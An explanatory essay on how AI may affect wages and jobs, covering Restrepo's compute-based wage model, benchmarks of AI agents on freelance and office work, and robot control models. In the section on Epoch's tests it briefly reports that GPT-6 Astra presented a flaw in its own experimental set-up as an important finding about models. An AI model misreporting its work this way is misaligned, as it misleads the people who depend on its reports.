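wage = value of a unit of compute × compute needed to replace the worker

Restrepo bases a person's wage on the most compute-intensive work they can do, since that is where human labour saves the most compute. If replacing an hour of that work takes five chip-hours, and each chip-hour adds $2 to output, the worker earns $10 an hour. At $12 an hour, an employer would use chips instead. People in supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than the value of the chip time needed to replace them. Restrepo's idea that AI may never take over much of today's work is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because these jobs survive when so many people can do them that wages are low.

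In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level, so wages stop growing while output continues to grow with compute. A growing share of income goes to the owners of the computers, and labour's share tends to zero. Restrepo then adds scientific research, which AI can also do. Better technology makes each unit of compute more productive, and by his formula it should raise wages too. Workers could then get steadily richer, even though labour's share still tends to zero.

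Restrepo also concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI. He imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly what they would have in the old economy. If that were more than they added to output in the AI economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive market would already have produced any such gain, so workers must add, and earn, at least as much on average as they did before AI.

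This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute, while today's wages already include gains from decades of computing. In Korinek and Suh's example, workers could lose 85 percent of their pay and still be no worse off than before any automation. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly argue that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They add that owners of AI companies might become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their labour is worth.

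The guarantee also requires that nothing except compute and labour be scarce. The workers in the AI-free zone would need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo accepts that his argument about wages then fails, but replies that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that AI would help produce more energy. The rise in total income could help a farmer who owns land but not one who rents it. Barnett reaches a much bleaker conclusion, largely because he expects shortages of these other resources to matter most in the end.

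### Gradual and sudden losses

Workers in Restrepo's model keep moving between tasks until AI reaches the last one they can do, and how much this hurts them depends on what limits automation. If AI can already do the tasks but chips are scarce, employers first automate the tasks that need the least compute. A worker who can do three tasks sees their pay fall for a while as AI takes over the first, then moves gradually to the second and the third. Pay has already reached the cap by the time AI starts on the third, so it doesn't drop suddenly. The worker keeps doing that task alongside AI, at a wage equal to the cost of having AI do the same work.

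If chips are plentiful and the only obstacle is not knowing how to automate a task, employers switch to AI as soon as researchers work out how. Until then, workers who can do bottleneck work that AI can't may earn far more than the cap, but their pay drops at once when AI can do their last remaining task. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compares this temporary premium with the pay of construction workers on data centres, who earn about 32 percent more than those on other sites. But a building boom would raise their pay whether or not AI could do their jobs.

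The conditions could also differ between occupations. Thompson and colleagues expect this, because some tasks need far more compute than others and better methods arrive at different times.

### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's model gives an upper limit on labour's share of income once AI can do everything:

labour's share ≤ human compute / (AI compute + human compute)

Human compute is the computing power needed to replace every worker. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the lower figure, replacing 3.5 billion workers would take 3.5 × 10^25 operations a second. Once the world's computers exceed that capacity, workers cannot receive more than half of all income.

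Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, but that figure comes from a 2023 estimate. In January 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At the H100's rated speed for the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems often use, that is about 3 × 10^22 operations a second.

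| AI compute, operations per second | Upper limit on labour's share |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^22 (January 2026) | 99.9% |
| 3.5 × 10^25 | 50% |
| 3.5 × 10^26 | 9% |
| 3.5 × 10^27 | 1% |

Compute would have to grow nearly 1,200-fold from its January 2026 level to reach the 50 percent line. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts its growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts it at 2.6-fold for the latest year. At those rates, compute would reach the line between late 2031 and mid-2033. If replacing a worker takes 10^18 operations a second, compute would reach it between 2035 and 2038.

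The limit applies only if AI can do every task by these dates, so they are not forecasts of when labour's share will fall. Estimates of the brain's computing power are also a poor measure of the computation needed to replace a worker. Korinek and Suh note that a computer can do in one operation a sum that may take a brain the equivalent of billions. A job made up of such sums would have a very low cap on its wage.

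Counting AI agents avoids the comparison with brains. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. That is 1 to 5 percent of the number of human workers. The lower brain estimate gives a fairly close result, since the growth rates above would bring it to the equivalent of 20 million to 33 million workers by the end of 2027. But agents can work all night, and smaller, more efficient models could run as billions of agents.

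Compute may not keep growing this fast. Thompson and colleagues point out that annual improvement in ordinary computer processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018, and that chip components are approaching the size of atoms. AI compute has kept growing since they wrote, but largely because companies have bought many more chips, which they can't do indefinitely. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would remain cheaper for some of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

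### Weak links

AI might take much longer to transform the economy if even a few tasks remain difficult. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), because output can't grow much faster than the slowest essential task. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive (reported in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

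Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for, and σ measures how easily other tasks can substitute for the ones that remain. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output then rises by less than a fifth with their preferred σ of 0.3, by half with σ at 0.5, and to more than triple its original level with σ at 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure well for technologies that don't exist yet.

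Weak links slow growth, but they can greatly benefit the people who do them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, labour's share of income eventually rises towards 100 percent, because everything else becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes on human work. If machines can do every task, labour's share falls to zero. If automation continues roughly as it has in American business since 1950, the two futures in their model look almost identical for the next 75 years, so today's growth figures are almost no help in predicting which one we are heading for. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, the model's two futures diverge much sooner, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

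Restrepo disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less about economics than about what AI will be able to do. A weak link is a bottleneck, and Restrepo also expects people who work at bottlenecks to be well paid until AI can replace them. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) gives reasons to think AI would replace them sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to work on the tasks holding them back. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. These are serious omissions for predicting the effects of AI agents, because high pay for the last human tasks would make automating them especially profitable.

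### When buyers or laws insist on a person

People might keep some jobs even if machines could do them better. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since much of the appeal of sport is in human struggle and achievement. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to reserve for people, such as the work of priests and judges. They find that if there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also raise wages, but society would give up a growing fraction of its potential output.

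Restrepo doubts that the human touch would matter much if a machine were good enough. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI system had the skill of the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse better treatment for a sick child because it came from a machine. His model can represent a preference for people as extra compute that AI needs to make up for not being human. This raises the cap on a therapist's wage but doesn't remove it.

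This reply is convincing for medicine, where most patients mainly want to get better. It is less convincing for sport, because a faster robot would not be a better sprinter in the sense spectators care about. If the law makes a court's judgment valid only when a human judge gives it, no amount of compute can replace the judge. Restrepo's assumption that AI can do all work fails in such cases, though his other conclusions could survive if the economy can grow without much more of that work. Thompson and colleagues think a weaker assumption would be enough for growth, namely that AI can do some set of tasks whose expansion keeps the economy growing.

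How much people spend on human work matters more for wages than how many jobs require a person. Suppose labour now receives 60 percent of income, and AI makes the economy ten times larger. If people spend 10 percent of their income on work that only humans may do, and wages for all other work are negligible, total pay is two-thirds higher than before. Total pay is unchanged if they spend 6 percent, and falls by 83 percent if they spend 1 percent.

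Spending might well exceed 6 percent, since people tend to spend more on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. But this would support jobs only if customers wanted a person to provide those services, and not just better health or a better film. The money would also have to reach more than a few stars. Money spent on care could employ many more displaced workers than the same amount spent on sport, because a carer can sit with only a few patients, while a million people can watch the same sprinter.

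## How broad AI agents are at computer work

The models of what people would earn once AI can do every task apply to a future that has not arrived. Someone who loses a job this year needs to know whether today's AI agents can also do the work she would try next, well enough for an employer to accept.

A test helps show whether displaced workers have other work to move into only if it covers several of the occupations they might choose and judges the results as an employer would. Even then, the average score can mislead. Suppose a laid-off graphic designer could move into web design, video editing, animation or product modelling. An agent could average 50 percent across these fields by completing every project in two of them and none in the others, which would leave her two fields to move into. It could also average 50 percent by completing half the projects in each field, in which case it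 would compete with her in all four.

### The Remote Labor Index

The closest test is the Remote Labor Index, which the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects, most of them samples of past work that the researchers bought from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on the site, including architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and game development. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project and charged an average of $633. A few large commissions raise these averages, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

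An agent gets the client's brief and files, works alone, and hands in a result. Human judges compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

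In thirteen months the best score rose from 6 projects to 99.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in early July that Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of projects, while the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8 percent. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The 16.1 percent figure matches 35 successes in those 218. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6 percent. The 15.8 percent figure matches 38 successes in all 240, so the judges probably finished the rest later.

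Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reproduces the launch table, in which the model scores 41.3 percent on a set of 240 projects, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, which is only two months older. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports scores of 21.3 percent for Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project. Because the set is small, chance in which projects the researchers collected could shift Fable 5.2's score by about six points either way, far less than its 20-point lead over Opus 5.5.

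Some of the earlier rise came from better working conditions. In the first round, agents had one hour and a budget of $30 for each project. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to use. A second agent also criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. But better conditions don't explain most of the rise. Opus 4.5 scored less than 4 percent even after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software, and GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3 percent in the July round. The improved scores are the right ones for judging the competition workers face, because an employer would use the better set-up anyway.

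### What agents got wrong, and in which fields

The first agents mostly failed in obvious ways. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts poor quality, such as childlike drawings, at 45.6 percent of failures and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, at 35.7 percent. Other agents handed in corrupt files, or drew a house that changed shape from one view to the next. (Some projects failed in more than one way.)

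By July the failures were harder to spot. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block. Fable 5 also animated a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company more smoothly than older models had. The Center for AI Safety judged that none of Fable 5's three results was good enough for a client to accept as finished work.

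The agents' early successes were concentrated in audio work (such as sound effects and separating vocals from music), logos and advertising images, report writing, and data collection. A sound editor would need years to become a good logo designer, but both kinds of work were easy for the agents. One system can therefore do work in fields that a worker could not easily move between. Somebody looking for a new trade might find that agents have taken over a very different occupation but not one similar to their own.

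The index is too small to measure success rates precisely in each field, though, because its 240 projects are spread over 23 fields, or about ten in each. If an agent completed four out of ten animation projects, its true success rate in animation could easily be 15 percent or 70 percent. The graphic designer would need to know whether Fable 5.2 does about 40 percent of the work in every field or nearly all the work in some fields and almost none in others, and its total of 99 is consistent with both.

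The gains may be spread across many fields. In July the Center for AI Safety identified operating professional software as the skill at which agents were still weakest, and architects, animators and product designers all depend on it. An agent that learns to see what is on the screen and use the program properly should improve in all of those fields at about the same time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists vision among the new model's improvements, and 56 more completed projects in two months looks more like the removal of a shared weakness than separate progress in each trade. OpenAI's models are improving at this too. *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, in roughly half the time the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took to score 65.7 percent. If agents do improve in many fields at once, displaced workers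 would have little other work to move to, but proving this would take hundreds more projects, enough to compare fields.

The choice of projects also raises the score in some ways and lowers it in others. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with clients, such as tutoring, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out back-end programming, which judges could not easily inspect in a web browser and which agents are probably good at. Freelancers chose which of their old projects to sell to the researchers, for $41 on average, and may have picked work they were proud of. A second freelancer would not match the first on every project, so the human level on this scale is probably below 100 percent.

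The judges' reliability is harder to assess. They agreed with each other about 94 percent of the time in the original study, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each passed a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree 95 percent of the time. Two projects in five now pass, so the judges face harder decisions.

### Why longer projects were not harder

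Researchers often measure an AI system's ability by the longest task it can reliably complete, based on how long the task would take a person. This measure works well for programming. It suggests that workers could protect themselves from automation by moving to bigger projects. If a serious mistake is equally likely in every hour's worth of work, an agent that completes 40 percent of ten-hour projects will complete only 0.4^4, or about 3 percent, of forty-hour ones.

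When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken the professional, agents succeeded about as often on the longer ones as on the shorter ones, or slightly more often. The agents took minutes to do coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Many of the hours in a long project go into fiddly details. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a project in which a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds. An agent that can make one such animation can probably make five, and it can go back and repair its mistakes.

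Fable 5 had fewer than 40 successes across the groups, so chance could hide a modest decline, but a fall as steep as the one in the calculation would still have shown up. The size of a commission is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe from AI, and a displaced worker would do better to look at what the work consists of.

### Automated judges and the cost of checking

Paying people to judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The Center tuned the judge until it passed work from four earlier models at the same rate as the human judges, 3.3 percent, then tried it on two newer models.

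| Model | Human judges passed | AI judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did. According to the Center for AI Safety, this is because judging a project takes the same skills as doing it. The judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shape from all sides, as with GPT-5.5's bathroom. An agent that can't do this reliably will be fooled by a good picture.

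If an employer relied on such a judge, at least 65 percent of the GPT-5.5 work it passed would be unacceptable, even if it passed every acceptable piece. Better agents may also be better judges, since doing work and judging it are such similar skills, and Fable 5.2 might check work much more reliably than the agent in this experiment. Until somebody shows that, the cost of using an agent has to include paying a person to check the results.

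### What an accepted project costs

The price of an attempt understates what an employer pays, because the successful attempts have to cover the cost of the failed ones:

cost per accepted project = cost per attempt / automation rate

If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, its 15.8 percent success rate would put the cost of each accepted project at about $950, 50 percent more than the $633 that professionals charged on average. On that basis, Opus 4.8, a weaker model with a $50 budget and an 8.3 percent success rate, was better value in July, at about $600. Fable 5.2, with the same budget as Fable 5, would bring the cost down to about $360. These figures are upper limits, because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets high enough that most projects would finish without using them up.

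Finding the failures also costs money. The freelancers earned about $22 an hour, so paying one to inspect each result for two hours would add $44 to every attempt. The client still needs somebody to do the projects that the agent failed. If failures are as common among expensive projects as among cheap ones, the average bill looks like this.

| | Professional only | Fable 5 first | Fable 5.2 first |
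|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's attempt | – | $150 | $150 |
| Two hours of checking | – | $44 | $44 |
| Professional for the failures | $633 | $533 | $372 |
| Total per project | $633 | $727 | $566 |

Trying the agent first saves money only if

automation rate > (cost of attempt + cost of checking) / professional's price

which here is 194/633, or about 31 percent. Fable 5 was well below that line in July and Fable 5.2 was above it in November, so on these assumptions agents went from a waste of money to a saving of about 11 percent in four months. A small change in a score can matter a great deal to employers near the break-even point and hardly at all elsewhere. Going from 2.5 to 15.8 percent would not have persuaded this client to change anything.

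At these costs, the agent would have to succeed 97 percent of the time to be worth trying on a median project at $200. Small projects probably take the agent less computing and the checker less time, so the true figure should be lower, but agents may well become worthwhile for big projects before small ones. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate a saving, which they call "autoflation", by choosing the cheapest successful method for each project. This calculation leaves out what the client spent on failed attempts, so it overstates the saving for anyone who can't tell in advance which projects the agent will get right.

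A model's price per unit of text is a poor predictor of these bills. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at one setting, while Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 for almost the same score, even though Opus costs half as much per unit of text. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, adds that running Fable 5.2 at maximum effort raised the cost to $44.70 and gave a lower score than the next-highest setting. If the same were true of freelance projects, an employer who picked the right model and setting could do much better than the table suggests.

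### Tests of office work

Most people who lose office jobs are more likely to look for other work with documents and spreadsheets than to try to become animators. Agents have done much better, and for longer, at that work than at animation.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks that professionals wrote to represent 44 occupations in nine large industries. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a hospital supplier's customer, and another is to write up an insurance investigation from two field reports. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied on 74 percent of tasks, according to Brand and Burnham. The ordinary GPT-5.2 reached 71 percent, but it completed only 2.5 percent of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

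Both scores can be right because they measure very different work. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce a text or an office document. Some quirks also help the AI. For example, about one task in 20 assumes a date that has already passed, so a model asked to analyse an energy market as events unfold can look up what happened.

APEX-Agents, from the recruiting and data company Mercor, covers far fewer occupations: investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its tasks are shorter, at about two hours, but the agent has to find what it needs in folders full of irrelevant files. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, with papers from an unrelated client mixed in. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of required facts. Such answers are much easier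 to check than a 3D model, so the overrating that made the automated judge unreliable for freelance projects is probably a smaller problem here.

The best score on APEX-Agents was 30 percent in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 percent on an updated version of the test. Mercor's results for a single model in different fields are a better measure of breadth. Opus 5.5 scored 73.5 percent on the banking, consulting and law tasks, 67.6 percent in software engineering and 61.8 percent in accounting. The tests differ in difficulty, so the order means little, but the model scored above 60 percent on all three. A junior consultant who retrained as an accountant would be moving to work that the same model can also do much of.

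Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a wider range of work, with 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes the most tasks, 45.9 percent, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI are within four percentage points of it. The results are good evidence that agents can do some work in almost every branch, but with only about two tasks per branch, they don't show how well agents do in any particular one.

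### Partial credit and finished work

Gemini 4 Carbon's average score on the same leaderboard is 77.4 percent, far above its pass rate, because an agent can do most of a task correctly and still fail it. The size of the gap depends on how strict the pass mark is.

Suppose each task has 20 requirements, and an agent meets each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 90 percent. If passing a task requires meeting at least 19 of the 20, the agent passes only 39 percent of tasks. An agent that meets each requirement 80 percent of the time passes just 7 percent. A seemingly small rise in the average score, from 80 to 90 percent, therefore multiplies the number of finished tasks by more than five.

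Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests agents on tax work with 50 professional assignments that include 1,789 files. Agents are also supposed to notice problems that some of the clients have overlooked. To pass, an agent has to meet 95 percent of the requirements, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 does in 10.8 percent of attempts and Opus 5.5 in 9.2 percent. Taken alone, Opus 5.5's score of 61.8 percent in accounting could suggest that tax advisers will soon be replaced, and its 9.2 percent here could suggest that they are safe. *DAYJOB*'s stricter standard is closer to what a client pays for, since a tax return with one serious error can be worse than none. Scores on such a strict standard can also jump suddenly.

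Meeting more requirements doesn't always make work better. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 meets more of the written requirements than Opus 5.5, but Opus wins slightly more often when judges compare their work directly, at a rate equivalent to about 52 wins in 100.

### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group that tracks AI computing power, tried to use agents to automate five kinds of work that its employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The agents had to gather their own background information and use the office's tools. Epoch graded them by the standard it would apply to a colleague, and a score of 100 percent would mean that it could hand over the task.

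In October 2026 the leading agents, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22 percent of its test runs could not produce an answer. It then reported this flaw in its own set-up as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, with plenty of examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced one crammed with information. Agents generally did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that required taste or judgment.

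A second round in November included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The agents' failure on every task understates what they can do, because Epoch removes tasks from the test once agents can do them. It dropped basic chart-making after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and has partly automated that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the test will keep showing that agents fail, however much work they take over. Epoch is also a small organisation of specialists, and a shop's accounts department might accept a lower standard of work.

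Still, these results are the most informative for someone looking for a job, because a real employer set the standard and stood to gain from handing the work over. Epoch's researchers tried to hand agents part of their own week's work and mostly could not. The prospects of their next job applicant depend on how long a person takes to make an agent's flawed draft acceptable. An employee who can do that in ten minutes could soon do several people's work, but one who has to redo the analysis to find the errors saves very little time.

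### From tasks to jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not show that AI could do whole jobs. In all three, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in a result. An employee spends much of the week asking questions to find out what the client or manager wants, remembering what the company tried last year, and changing plans when somebody objects. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents took over the self-contained tasks, professionals would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

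This was written in February 2026, when the best score on the index was 4 percent, but the argument is about what the tests leave out, so it doesn't depend on the scores. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) makes a similar distinction after using the new model. He considers it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. He calls its ability "jagged", meaning very strong in some places and well below human level in others, and says that the weak spots are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder for employers to anticipate.

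The argument gives more reason to think that some jobs will remain than that there will be enough for everyone who wants one. A design studio with ten people might need all ten to talk to clients for part of the day, or it might have three of them do all the talking while agents do the drawing. We can't tell from the tests which is more likely.

The gap between these tests and real jobs doesn't protect all workers equally. Brand and Burnham point out that the tidy instructions in the Remote Labor Index are fairly realistic for freelancing, where the client usually hands over a brief and some files and waits for the result. Self-contained projects make up most of a freelance animator's job. An illustrator who is laid off by an advertising agency and plans to sell illustrations online until a better job comes along would be moving from work these tests represent badly to work they represent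 fairly well.

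## How broad robots are at physical work

Someone whose office skills have lost their value could train as an electrician, or take a job in a warehouse, a kitchen or a care home. An agent that only uses a computer can't take over those jobs. A robot might, and how soon depends on how many kinds of physical work one robot can do.

A typical industrial robot does one task. An engineer programs an arm to follow a fixed path, such as the seam of a car door, and the arm welds along that path thousands of times a day. The factory has to deliver every door to the same place, and it puts a fence around the arm because the arm would not stop for a person in its way. When the door's design changes, the engineer has to program a new path. A generalist robot model works from camera images and written instructions, so in principle the same robot could both stack shelves and wash dishes.

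### From camera images to movements

Language models came into robotics as planners. In 2022 Google's SayCan used one to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like fetching a rag. Separate software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part, as Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The next year, Google researchers took a model that could already interpret text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model. Such a model controls a robot in a loop:

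1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors report the position of the robot's arms.
2. Software turns the images and an instruction, such as moving a banana to the number 3, into lists of numbers that the model can process together.
3. The model calculates where the gripper should go next, at what angle, and whether it should be open or closed.
4. Conventional software works out how far each joint has to turn.
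5. The arm moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second, too few for many tasks. Some later systems use two models, a slow one to interpret the scene and a fast one to move the arm. The fast model in Figure AI's Helix adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

The demonstrations usually come from people. An operator moves one arm by hand, an identical arm on the robot copies it, and a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the model until its predicted movements are close to the operator's. Collecting demonstrations this way is slow. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 100 demonstrations for each of 18 tasks, which produced less than 18 hours of data. They used four operators so that the model wouldn't learn only one person's habits.

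Roboticists say a model "generalises" when it copes with something its training did not include, which could be an unfamiliar cup, an unfamiliar kitchen, a new task, or a robot with different arms. Whether robots can work in unfamiliar kitchens matters most to cleaners and carers, who work in other people's homes. For anyone looking for work that robots can't do, the most important question is whether robots can take on new tasks, because a robot that needs 100 fresh demonstrations for every task is still fairly narrow.

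### Results in simulation

Chen and colleagues collected this data for a test also called RoboDojo. It has 42 simulated tasks as well as the 18 real ones, and it tests most of these kinds of generalising separately. In simulation, a two-armed robot has to do things like push tubes into narrow holes or repeat the order in which another arm put objects in a basket. For 12 of the tasks, half the attempts take place in scenes with new lighting, backgrounds and objects, and up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. For another eight, developers get demonstrations of the skills involved but not of the tasks themselves.

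In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, control the simulated robot without first training the model on robots. Astra used the camera images to choose every target for the grippers. It attempted each task 50 times and ranked above all 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The table shows the percentage of attempts that fully succeeded for Astra and the two best specialised models.

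| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied scenes and objects | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Tasks without demonstrations | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Many steps | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

The specialised models almost always failed at tasks they had not seen demonstrated. Astra had seen no demonstrations of any of the tasks, and it performed about equally well across different kinds of task, except those that required precise movements. It pushed a T-shaped block into position in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 0.7 percent for the best specialised model. In a task based on mahjong, Astra could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while GalaxeaVLA succeeded 90 percent of the time. When building a tower, Astra sometimes knocked over the blocks already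 in place while reaching for the next one.

The comparison favours Astra a little, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a written description of each task and its stages, which the specialised models did not have. But the description can't explain much of the result, because an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, also received it and succeeded in less than 1 percent of attempts.

Scores have risen quickly since September. In October a system from Manifold AI scored 46.58, counting partial credit, while Astra scored 28.97 on the same measure, according to 雷峰网's *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent，Manifold AI 流形空间给「机器人自进化」技术路线立标杆*. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, up from 27.6 percent for the previous version. DoNews' *话痨”Fable 5.2* calls this the largest gain among the long tasks in Anthropic's launch table.

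A robot that replaced a cleaner or a warehouse worker would also have to walk. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and programs it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November version, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model succeeded every time at walking to a goal without moving a package, and Astra never failed at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at loading a washing machine ended with any laundry inside. The models are probably further from replacing a kitchen porter than the piano playing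 suggests.

### Results on real robots

Simulators are cheap and safe, but they imitate friction, soft materials and faulty sensors imperfectly. NVIDIA has found that robot models rank in much the same order on its simulated test as on RoboArena, a test on real robots. The simulated test is therefore useful for choosing between two models, but both could still do far worse in a real kitchen than in a simulated one.

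In September the testing group Robocurve connected Astra to a real robot arm. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In the simulation, Astra was also good at choosing and placing objects but bad at fitting them together.

Astra can also adapt to an unfamiliar robot body. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), it controlled a two-armed robot it had never trained on, always identified the right objects, and made progress towards the goal even without a demonstration. Demonstrations helped it less than they helped a specialised model, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments a single demonstration made Astra slightly worse overall. Showing it a task once, the usual way to teach a new employee, does not yet seem to work reliably.

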